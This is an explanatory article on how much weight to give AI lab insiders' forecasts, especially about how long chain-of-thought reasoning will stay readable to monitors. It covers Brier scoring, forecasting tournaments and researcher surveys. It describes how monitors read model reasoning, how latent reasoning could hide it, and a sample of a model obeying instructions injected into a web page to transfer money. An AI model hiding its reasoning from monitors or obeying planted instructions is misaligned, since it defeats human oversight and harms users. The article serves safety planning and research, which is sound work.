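# How much weight to give AI lab insiders' forecasts of safety-relevant model properties

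## Lab insiders' forecasts and how forecasts are scored

Lab insiders' forecasts are predictions about future AI models by people who work, or recently worked, at the companies that train the most capable ones, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of these predictions concern safety, such as whether a coming model will be able to hide its intentions or how long people will still be able to follow its reasoning. Insiders often make their predictions in interviews, essays and calls with reporters, and outsiders who have to plan for the next generation of models may have little other evidence. Meteorologists and psychologists have developed good ways to measure a forecaster's skill, but those methods need more information than a remark to a reporter usually contains.

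### Who counts as an insider, and what insiders forecast

A lab insider is a current or recent employee of a company that trains frontier AI models (the most capable of their time) who has access to unpublished results or plans. This includes an engineer who has watched a training run but excludes employees who know only what their company publishes, whatever their job title. Outsiders can become insiders. Tomek Korbak worked at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, when Korbak, Balesni and colleagues published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper on reading models' reasoning. The credits of OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) list him for work he did while at OpenAI.

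An insider may forecast a technical trend, a result colleagues have already seen privately, or a decision the insider's own company will make. *An Alien Mind* (2026), an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, contains all three kinds of statement.

Jakub Pachocki described a trend in oversight, writing that OpenAI's ability to rely on reading its models' reasoning was "progressively diminishing". Outsiders can check a trend against their own measurements, at least on public models, so the insider's advantage here is mostly better and earlier data.

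Insiders' forecasts can also draw on private results. Pachocki recalled that in mid-2023 a research project called RLSlow gave OpenAI the first results that convinced him the training of reasoning models would scale. OpenAI released its first such model, o1-preview, in September 2024. An OpenAI researcher who predicted in late 2023 that models would soon get much better at hard problems could therefore have been reporting known results more than forecasting. The success of such a prediction is good evidence that the researcher had access to private results, but only weak evidence that they are good at forecasting.

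Pachocki also wrote that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". This is a statement of intent, and whether OpenAI follows through depends on what rivals do, on money, and on who inside the company decides what counts as "needed". Even a senior executive who knows the current plan perfectly may be wrong about next year's.

Real statements mix these. For example, a forecast of when models' reasoning will stop being readable depends on a trend (how training changes the text), private results (what internal prototypes already do) and company decisions (whether anyone chooses to ship a design whose reasoning can't be read). An insider can be well informed about one of these and guessing about the others.

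### Readable reasoning and why its lifespan matters

A language model computes in steps and can do only a limited amount of work on a problem in each one. It can get further by writing down an intermediate result, reading it back as input, and continuing from there. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this to writing out one's working in mathematics. The text a reasoning model writes for itself before it answers or acts is its chain of thought. Andresen, in *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret*, traces the technique to a 2021 paper by Nye and colleagues, who called it a "scratchpad", and the name "chain of thought" to Wei and colleagues in 2022.

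One reason this text carries real information is the structure of the transformer, the design behind nearly all frontier models. Within a step, information moves from earlier layers of the network to later ones, and it can return to earlier layers only through the written text. Korbak and colleagues conclude that any sufficiently long chain of dependent steps has to pass through the text. This doesn't guarantee that people can read it. Readability depends on models continuing to use words roughly as humans do, a habit they learn from human writing. Developers have also tended to reward reasoning models for the final answer and not the reasoning, which gives the models little direct incentive to make their reasoning look innocent.

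A chain of thought is legible if a person or another model can understand its text. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a model that has fallen for instructions planted on a web page and writes, "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) deliberately created illegible text to test a grading tool. One of their methods replaces words with random ones but keeps the grammar, so the sentence about transferring money might become "I'm folding gravel because the trumpet watered me to".

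Monitorability is how well a monitor, human or machine, can identify a model's behaviour from its chain of thought. It can fall even when every word is legible. If the same model had written only "Completing the payment step now", the English would be fine but the reason for the payment would be missing. Emmons and colleagues treat this as a separate property called coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to arrive at the same output. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability more broadly, to also include evidence from a system's actions and outputs.

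Latent reasoning is reasoning that a model carries out in its internal activations, the numbers passing between its layers, rather than in text. Its extreme form is often called neuralese. *What is neuralese?*, a forum post from September 2026, describes it as replacing the written journal with a long stream of numbers that the model feeds back to itself. One milder form is "recurrent depth", in which a model runs some of its layers in a loop and so does more reasoning before it writes anything.

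Safety researchers care when models' reasoning might stop being readable because they already rely on it. Pachocki described chain-of-thought monitoring as OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether its alignment training works. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) counted it among what may be only a few available means of control, and said that understanding how and when it might be lost was of the utmost importance. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, warned that technical and commercial pressures could end the opportunity to monitor models this way. A safety team that expects five more years of readable reasoning can build its oversight around it, but a team that expects only one has to start developing substitutes now, such as monitors that read activations directly, which are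 far less mature.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

A weather forecaster who says "70% chance of rain" on a hundred days is well calibrated if it rains on about seventy of them. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. A forecaster can have perfect calibration and no discrimination. For example, someone who says "30%" every morning in a town where it rains on 30% of days is perfectly calibrated, but these forecasts do not help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

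That 30% is a base rate, the frequency with which events of the same kind have happened. It is a starting estimate, made before anyone looks at the clouds. Scoring also requires resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether a forecast event has happened. For rain, they would specify the gauge, the hours and the minimum number of millimetres.

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the standard score in 1950. For N forecasts, with p the stated probability and o the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), the Brier score is

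(1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Lower Brier scores are better. An 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if the event doesn't happen and (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it does. A forecaster who knows nothing and says 50% scores 0.25 either way, which makes 0.25 a useful baseline.

Exaggerating increases a forecaster's expected penalty under this rule. If a forecaster believes the probability is p but states q, the expected penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to p(1 − p) + (q − p)². Only the second term depends on what the forecaster states, and it is zero only when q equals p.

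Now take an imaginary engineer at an AI company who makes ten forecasts in January about the year ahead.

| Event by 31 December | Stated probability | Happened? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New flagship model on sale | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| Flagship beats its predecessor on a named coding test | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| Older model sells at half its January price | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| Video model on sale | 90% | No | 0.81 |
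| New data centre running | 90% | No | 0.81 |
| Older model's weights free to download | 60% | No | 0.36 |
| Flagship wins a named mathematics contest | 60% | No | 0.36 |
| Voice product available in 50 languages | 60% | No | 0.36 |
| Model controls a robot in a customer's factory | 60% | No | 0.36 |
| Company sells its own chip | 60% | No | 0.36 |

The squared errors add up to 3.45, for a Brier score of 0.345. That is worse than the 0.25 the engineer would have scored by giving every event 50%, or the 0.21 from giving every event the actual base rate of 30%. She was still good at telling the likelier events from the less likely ones, since all three events that happened were among those she rated at 90% and none of those she rated at 60% happened. But her probabilities were far too high for both groups.

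In 1973, Allan Murphy, another meteorologist, published a decomposition of the Brier score that separates the two faults. The score equals calibration error, minus discrimination, plus the uncertainty of the events themselves.

- Calibration error is the average squared gap between what she said and how often it happened. Her 90% events came true 60% of the time and her 60% events never did, so it is (0.3² + 0.6²)/2 = 0.225.
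- Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall 30%. Both gaps are 0.3, which gives 0.09.
- Uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, whoever does the forecasting.

The sum, 0.225 − 0.09 + 0.21, is again 0.345. Someone who treated her "90%" as 60% and her "60%" as roughly zero would have scored 0.12, the best result of all. That correction is based on the answers to these questions, so it would help less on next year's. Still, a forecaster who errs consistently in one direction can be very useful to anyone who knows the direction, and finding it requires a record of her past forecasts.

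### Why safety-relevant properties are hard to score

Ten forecasts are barely enough to distinguish a calibrated forecaster from a badly overconfident one. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten events an 80% chance. If she is perfectly calibrated, there is still about a one in eight chance that six or fewer will happen. If events she rates at 80% really happen only 60% of the time, there is about a one in six chance that eight or more will happen. An insider who has made one public remark about readable reasoning has provided only one data point.

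The events being forecast also tend to happen once, if at all. Unlike rain, which recurs often, a shift away from readable reasoning in frontier models would happen only once, whether abruptly or gradually, so there is no earlier case from which to take a base rate. The closest available evidence is limited. OpenAI tracked monitorability across two of its large reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and reward) and found no meaningful decline, but noted that these were only two data points and that much larger runs could turn out differently. Eleven months later, after looking at other properties, OpenAI expected models to become harder to monitor as they scale. This is compatible with the earlier result, but a forecaster who had used the two runs as a base rate would have had very little evidence for it.

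A forecast's score also depends on how the measured property is defined. Emmons and colleagues' rubric grades legibility from 0 to 4, and gives 0 both to gibberish and to text in a different language from the user's question. A model that reasoned in fluent Chinese before answering an English question would score 0, though any Chinese speaker could follow the reasoning. Two people with identical expectations could therefore win or lose the same bet on "unreadable reasoning" depending on how the rubric treats language.

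Guan, Wang and colleagues use a different score in *Monitoring Monitorability*. They multiply the share of cases with the target behaviour that a monitor catches by the share of cases without it that the monitor correctly clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero. This score is closer to what safety teams need, but a better monitor can raise it even if the model has not changed. OpenAI's November 2026 study instead used two stand-ins for monitorability, which it called imperfect: how well a model solves problems without any chain of thought, and how well it can control what its chain of thought looks like. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared this control with monitorability across 12 models and found that the relationship depended on which control task and which monitoring test the researchers picked. Even if researchers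 agreed on a scale, they would still need a threshold, and Korbak and colleagues point out that it is unclear how much monitorability is enough for safety in a given use.

Some of the evidence needed to score forecasts is available only inside the labs. In September 2026, an anonymous source told *The Information* that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, used recurrent depth. Pachocki answered that the depth of its computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", Hashim reported. Depth here means how much thinking a model can do before it must write something down, so the figure could settle a forecast, but outsiders had no direct way to check it. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed that companies let third parties verify such figures for all their near-frontier models, including unreleased prototypes, by interviewing employees if necessary. Without such verification,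 someone who makes a forecast about hidden reasoning may work for the only organisation able to tell whether it came true.

### What an informal forecast leaves out

An informal forecast is a prediction made in passing, without a stated probability, exact deadline or agreed test of whether it came true. Pachocki gave a clear example in the week of Astra's release. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), he told reporters on a call that monitoring the thoughts of AI models would continue to get harder over time.

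It is a serious statement from someone in a position to know, but nobody can score it. "Would" might mean a probability of 60% or 99%, and if the prediction failed, the penalty would be 0.36 for the first and 0.98 for the second. "Over time" sets no deadline, so the prediction can never fail. "Harder" might refer to legibility, coverage, the catch rate of a particular monitor, or the hours of work involved. Adding a rough date helps only a little. An unnamed OpenAI researcher gave readable reasoning "about a year", which leaves open whether fourteen months would count and what exactly would have to be gone by then.

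A scorable version of the remark might give a 70% chance that by 31 December 2027 OpenAI's most capable public model will score at least 0.1 below GPT-6 Astra on Guan and colleagues' metric, with the same monitor and tests, in results from an outside evaluator. Each of these details affects the probability. If the monitor improves along with the models, 70% may be too high. The same speaker might say 10% if the legibility rubric replaced the metric, because a model can write good English and still leave out its reasons. A listener can guess the details missing from the original remark and turn it into a probability, but any score then partly reflects those guesses.

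## Tournaments and surveys on AI progress

Since 2016, researchers have collected thousands of AI forecasts with probabilities or dates, and enough time has passed to grade many of them. Few of the forecasters are known to have worked at frontier labs, so the results don't directly measure how accurate insiders are. But they show how well people who know the field have predicted its progress, which is the baseline insiders have to beat.

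### Experts against superforecasters

The most direct comparison comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. Others were superforecasters, people with a strong record on many scored forecasting questions but usually no special knowledge of the subject. The institute rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments, because it also wanted to know whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds.

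By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the institute graded the forecasts in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Four of the outcomes concerned AI performance. Three were scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), and the fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. Both groups had thought all four unlikely.

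| What happened | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (school competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If each row counts as a yes-or-no event, the experts' Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82, both far worse than the 0.25 baseline.

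The experts did better here, but all four events happened, so whoever gave higher probabilities was bound to score better. Higher probabilities may reflect an understanding of AI, or just high expectations of technology in general. The climate questions suggest that some of the experts' lead came from high expectations, because there too they expected more progress than the superforecasters did, and they were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts.

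The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the gap between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference was not statistically significant. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

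An insider who tends to expect fast progress in her own field will look well informed for as long as the field moves fast, so a few years of correct bullish forecasts about AI can't show whether she has real knowledge or just that tendency. A good short-term record also doesn't transfer easily to larger questions. The institute found that the correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their views about catastrophic risks by 2100 were all close to zero.

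An earlier contest gives some reason to think forecasters learn from their mistakes. According to the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a competition in mid-2021 in which superforecasters predicted benchmark scores for June 2022. They expected 57% on MMLU, but the best model got 68%. On MATH they expected about 13% and thought anything over 20% extremely unlikely, but the best model got 50%. Steinhardt's own MATH forecast had been even lower. In mid-2022, after seeing those results, he made predictions for July 2023. The MATH score fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU score at the 66th, both near the middle. This is one person's record on two questions, but he had a precise, failed forecast to learn from.

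### Trend lines as a benchmark

An expert's forecast is useful only if it is more accurate than one anyone could make by extending a trend line. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants in the 2022 tournament with two algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters failed to beat either. Taking the median of their answers raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm and no evidence that it beat the trend algorithm.

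The choice of questions explains part of this. Many were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules are hard to beat on both. A rule that always predicts no change is right every year until a sudden break, but then it misses the change people most want to predict. The loss of readable reasoning in AI models could be such a break.

Forecasters look better against a different baseline. Metaculus is a website where thousands of people make scored predictions. The forecaster Vasco Grilo compared its combined forecasts with a formula that estimates an event's probability from how often it has happened before. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* reports that Metaculus beat the formula by 1.25 points on Grilo's scale over 1,373 yes-or-no questions, but by only 0.88 on the 56 about AI. The AI questions may simply have been harder.

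Extending a trend also takes judgement, because the forecaster has to choose a scale. Suppose the best score on a hard benchmark rises from 2% to 4% in three months. A straight line adds two points a quarter and gives 20% after two more years. But the odds of a model solving a given problem have roughly doubled, from 1:49 to 1:24, and if they keep doubling every quarter, the score after two more years is 91%. Benjamin Todd, who writes about the pace of AI, names this as one of his own mistakes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). In August 2025 he forecast that models would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. They reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had also hedged between a slower trend from before 2024 and a faster one since, when he should have used the faster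 one.

The tournament's participants made a similar mistake about spending on AI. Both the experts and the superforecasters predicted that the most expensive training run of 2030 would cost only about $100 million to $180 million. Planned Obsolescence objected in 2023 that the largest run would probably pass $1 billion by 2025. A reader of the tournament's full report noted in the comments that the experts had started with much higher figures and lowered them after discussion with the superforecasters. On this question, at least, talking to skilled generalists seems to have made the experts less accurate.

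All of this assumes there is a trend to extrapolate. Capability benchmarks provide one, with new scores at every model release. For monitorability, OpenAI's comparison of two large training runs is about the closest thing to a trend in the public record.

### One-year forecasts and their error bars

Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked people to predict the state of AI a year later. It recruited mainly through X and its own newsletter, and 421 people answered. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, analysed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The table's last column gives the share of respondents' 80% intervals that contained the correct answer. An 80% interval is a range that the respondent thought was 80% likely to contain the answer.

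| Question | Value at the time | Median forecast | Result for end of 2025 | 80% intervals that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (real software bugs) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
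| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 57.7% |
| Americans naming technology as the top US problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

On RE-Bench, where a score of 1 is the level of a human expert, the median prediction was almost exactly right, though the final score came from a model that testers had run on only five of the seven tasks. Some respondents predicted scores above 1.82, roughly the highest possible.

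Forecasters guessed too high on SWE-Bench Verified. They reasoned that labs optimise hard for this test and that scores tend to climb quickly once they start. In its analysis, Epoch AI agrees with this reasoning and finds it slightly puzzling that the score stopped near 81%.

Among the benchmarks, respondents' forecasts were furthest off on Cybench, a hacking test. Some hadn't looked at the existing trend. Others wrongly thought labs would avoid publishing high scores because such scores would invite scrutiny.

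Optimists about OSWorld saw an engineering problem that effort would solve, while pessimists thought the tasks needed visual skills that language models lacked. But a model can do many of the tasks without looking at a screen. The maintainers also changed most of the tasks in July 2025. Epoch AI later raised the final result from 66.3% to 72.6%, so the interval figure for this row may be based on the older number.

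Forecasts for the FrontierMath benchmark show how much a single private result can improve a forecast. In December 2024 OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best known score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result among respondents who answered before the announcement, and about 10% above it among those who answered after. Anyone at OpenAI who had seen o3's scores in November could have made the same correction weeks before the public. They would also have started from a favorable figure, because OpenAI had measured the 24% itself and Epoch AI's best result for o3 was 18.7%.

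Epoch AI's analysis doesn't break accuracy down by expertise. Of the respondents, 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. The analysis does compare respondents who expected machines to beat humans at every task by 2030 with those who expected this later. On the research-related benchmarks, the later group did very slightly better (an average score of 0.059 against −0.014, on a scale where individuals ranged from about −6 to 2), a difference well within chance. Respondents' views on when human-level AI will arrive apparently had little bearing on how accurately they forecast one year ahead.

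The revenue forecasts were the furthest off. The $4.7 billion starting figure used an OpenAI number from August 2024, and a better estimate for the end of that year was $6.4 billion. But many respondents also assumed revenue would grow two- to threefold a year, and it grew nearly fivefold. Even tripling the better estimate gives only $19.2 billion.

Respondents' 80% intervals were surprisingly well calibrated on the benchmarks. Averaged across the five, about 81% of the intervals contained the true value. Fewer than half of respondents gave intervals, and those who did may have been the more careful ones.

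Respondents to another survey from the same winter did much worse. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2025) asked readers of his website thirty questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, and for many of them he wanted a range that the reader was 90% sure would contain the answer. One was about the share of human competitors that the best AI system would beat in a programming contest. Readers gave ranges so narrow and so far apart that no single value fell within more than half of them. Whatever the answer turned out to be, at most half of the ranges could be right, when about 90% should have been. Carlini found the same overconfidence across the questions.

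Some readers gave forecasts that were already wrong when they made them. A few set the top of their range for programming below the middle of the field, a level that Carlini thought an existing model, o1, had probably already passed. Others excluded $1 from their range for the future price of a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), although tokens from a model close to the best already cost about that much.

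The AI Digest gave its respondents a current score on a familiar scale and asked them to forecast the score one year ahead. Carlini asked about dates further ahead, often without a series of past values to extrapolate from, which is probably why his readers did worse. A forecast of when models' reasoning will become unreadable looks much more like an answer to one of Carlini's questions.

### What forecasters missed in 2026

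The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed experts, superforecasters and the public monthly since the summer of 2025 through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The launch report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), presents the survey as a way to map what these groups believe and why. Only a few of the survey's questions have resolved so far, and AI has mostly progressed faster than respondents predicted.

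The clearest case concerns the length of software tasks that AI can do, measured by the time a human expert would need. In spring 2026 the best model on the evaluation group METR's scale could do tasks of about an hour and a half with 80% success. The panel's median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from the experts, 3.5 from the superforecasters and 3 from the public. The survey opened on April 20. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that on May 8, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The increase was more than four-fifths of what the experts had expected by December, and it came less than three weeks after the survey opened.

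Todd went through eighteen months of such forecasts in October 2026, and most of the misses he found were in the same direction.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by end of 2026, well above the average forecast | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90bn by end of 2026 | $100bn by July 2026 |

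According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they expected in six months took six to eighteen months.

That ranking is the best recent evidence for listening to people inside the companies, but it has the same weakness as the four AI questions from 2022. Progress was fast, so anyone who had predicted fast progress looked accurate. Todd also discusses only a selection of forecasts, doesn't compute a common score for the groups, and includes his own forecasts among those he assesses. The cautious majority did fine on questions about slower changes. Most forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. Todd's own bullish revenue forecast may still prove too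 high. His median for all frontier companies at the end of 2026 was $225 billion.

Mathematics produced the biggest surprise. LEAP asked experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. These are seven famous problems, each with a million-dollar reward. The technology writer Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the most confident quarter of experts gave 81% and the least confident quarter 30%. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a long-standing problem of this sort was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI appears to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, which he had given a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He had expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding something new, but it turned out to be small.

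The LEAP panel has raised its estimates of AI's effect on society, and the superforecasters have raised theirs the most. LEAP asks members to rate that effect by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Superforecasters now expect AI to manage eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts do. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected slower progress than experts on every AI benchmark, so which group expects faster progress can change.

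### Researchers' dates, and how wording moves them

The longest record comes from Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, who has run four surveys of researchers who published at leading AI conferences. In 2016 she and her colleagues asked 352 of them when AI would reach each of 32 milestones. Alexander graded the answers in 2023, using each milestone's median date, and the forecasts looked excellent. Six milestones had come earlier than predicted and six later. Only one miss fell outside their 90% intervals. They had been sure that AI would by then beat the best humans at the video game Angry Birds.

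Grace repeated the questions in summer 2022 with mostly new respondents, who forecast poorly. Nine milestones came earlier than the median forecast and none came later, and eight of the nine fell outside the 90% intervals. Some had happened before the survey went out. For example, a poker program had beaten champions in 2019, but respondents expected that in 2027. ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey closed, met five more milestones that they had put four to ten years away. They also ranked the tasks poorly. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which they expected AI to master the tasks and the actual order.

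His explanation is that respondents were partly reporting how hard a task sounds. They give about three years for a task that sounds easy, five to ten for a medium one, and fifty for a hard one, no matter when they are asked. The dates partly fit this explanation. The surveys were six years apart, so fixed answers would have made the predicted dates six years later, but the typical date became only three years later. In 2016, "about six years" happened to be right for many language tasks. By 2022 it was badly wrong for the same tasks, and the researchers' familiarity with the field hadn't helped them see this.

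Even the 2016 results look less impressive now. A grader in 2023 could count only milestones that had happened or were overdue, which left out AI proving theorems fit for the top mathematics journals. The 2016 median for that milestone was 2066, but by October 2026, as Todd notes, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, so the forecast was off by forty years.

The surveys also show how much forecasts depend on the form of the question. For the 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers and split them at random into two halves. They asked both halves when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. One half gave the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, while the other gave the probability of it happening by fixed dates, usually 10,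 20 and 50 years ahead. The first half's answers put the 50% point 17 years away, and the second half's put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues don't know which wording is more accurate, so they average the two. The 17-year gap between the wordings is larger than the 13 years by which the combined estimate had moved closer since 2022, a period that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

The answers to a second pair of questions were further apart. Researchers gave a combined 50% date of 2047 for machines being able to do all *tasks* better than people, but 2116 for machines being able to fully automate all *occupations*. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the second date should hardly be later than the first, yet the gap was over sixty years in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Grace and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. People who got the occupations question had first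 thought about truck drivers, surgeons and other particular jobs, which may have made the obstacles more vivid. Some may have been picturing firms adopting the machines, when the question was only about what would be feasible. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the headline dates also depend on analysts' judgement calls in fitting a curve to each person's three answers and then combining the curves.

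In *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute announced that experts saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But the question had asked panellists to predict how the panel itself would judge progress in 2030. A panellist could be certain that progress would be moderate and still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid, so the figure was not a probability of rapid progress. After readers pointed this out, the institute reworded the launch post and the report.

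The form of a question can shift conference authors' forecasts by 17 years, so the wording of a question put to an insider matters too. A reporter who asks "When will you stop being able to read the models' reasoning?" is asking for a date, the form that drew earlier answers in Grace's surveys. The same person might give a less alarming answer to "How likely is it that you'll still be able to read it in 2030?" Press reports often print the answer without the question.

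### Where insiders and safety come in

None of these studies compares people who have seen unpublished results with people who haven't, so none can show whether access improves a forecast. LEAP comes closest to having the right participants. Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts: 57 industry professionals, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 97 staff of policy think tanks. The institute found no systematic differences between the professions in its first three rounds. But "industry professional" is a wide category that can include people who sell AI software, and they know no more about a frontier lab's next model than economists do. Grace chose respondents by their publications, which brings in some lab researchers and many university ones. About 15% of those invited in 2023 replied, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

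Nearly all the questions in these studies are about what AI can do or how much money it makes, which are easy to resolve because benchmark scores and revenue estimates are public. No forecaster had to predict whether a model would hide its intentions, or whether a monitor reading its chain of thought would catch it.

A few questions came close to covering safety-relevant model properties. Carlini asked whether the transformer, whose structure forces it to do long reasoning in text, would still be the dominant design for AI models. His readers were almost certain that it would still dominate in 2027 and highly confident that it wouldn't in 2030. Carlini remarked that three years is a short time for such a change, though the transformer itself was only a few years old. METR (2025) ran a small pilot with eight experts and ten superforecasters on whether AI would speed up AI research and how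 that would affect society. This is closer to what safety planners need, but with so few experts, a couple of unusual respondents can shift the result.

The AI Digest survey contains the nearest thing to a scored safety forecast. OpenAI rates its models' dangers by category, and respondents estimated the chance that each rating would rise during 2025. The median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for a model's ability to act autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The Brier score for those medians is 0.26, about the same as forecasting 50% every time. According to Epoch AI, many respondents reasoned that models would struggle to come up with truly new threats. They didn't expect models to reach the higher rating by giving meaningful help to people with only basic training, but models did.

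For the fourth category, persuasion, respondents gave a 40% chance that the rating would go up, but OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025, so the question could not be resolved. Skill at reading trends would not have helped respondents foresee this, though someone involved in the decision at OpenAI might have known.

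## Expert forecasts of technical change in other fields

Other fields have longer forecasting records than AI, and the forecasters are often practitioners predicting what they work on. Weather forecasters do this well, but wind power specialists did badly at predicting costs, which fell about as much in five years as the specialists had expected in sixteen.

### Weather forecasters and the conditions for good judgement

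In 1965 the US National Weather Service began adding probabilities to its public rain forecasts nationwide. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) reviewed results from this programme and from experiments with temperature forecasts. It concluded that forecasters could give calibrated probabilities (meteorologists call them "reliable") for both. Temperature forecasts can be given as credible intervals, as in *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting* (Murphy and Winkler, 1974). These work like the 80% intervals in the AI Digest survey.

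Rain forecasters get unusually good feedback. Suppose a forecaster makes one forecast a day and says "70%" on 36 days of the year. If it rains on only 18 of those days, when she expected about 25, the gap is too big to put down to luck. She can check each forecast against a rain gauge within a day, so she can find and correct her error within a year.

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) generalizes this kind of observation. Daniel Kahneman had spent his career showing how professionals' intuitions go wrong, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders whose intuitions were remarkably good. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. They concluded that skilled intuition needs two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to contain valid cues about what will happen next, and the person must have had a real chance to learn those cues through long practice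 with quick, unambiguous feedback.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care units meet both conditions. Some could detect a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Stock pickers fail the first condition, because any public information that predicted a share's price would already be in the price. Kahneman and Klein put long-term political forecasts in the same class, citing Philip Tetlock's finding that highly educated specialists did no better at them than newspaper readers.

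A profession can meet the conditions for one task and miss them for another. Weather forecasters are worse at predicting hail than rain or temperature, and auditors who are good with accounts receivable may be much worse at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is normal. It also makes people overconfident. A financial analyst gets plenty of feedback on her short-term judgements about a company, so she has good reason to be confident in them. That confidence can spread to her long-term judgements, because feedback on those is too late, sparse and ambiguous to correct it.

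How sure an expert sounds is a poor guide to how accurate she is. People tend to feel confident when their information is consistent, even if they have little of it. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt certain he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that his predictions were almost worthless, but he still felt certain about each new candidate.

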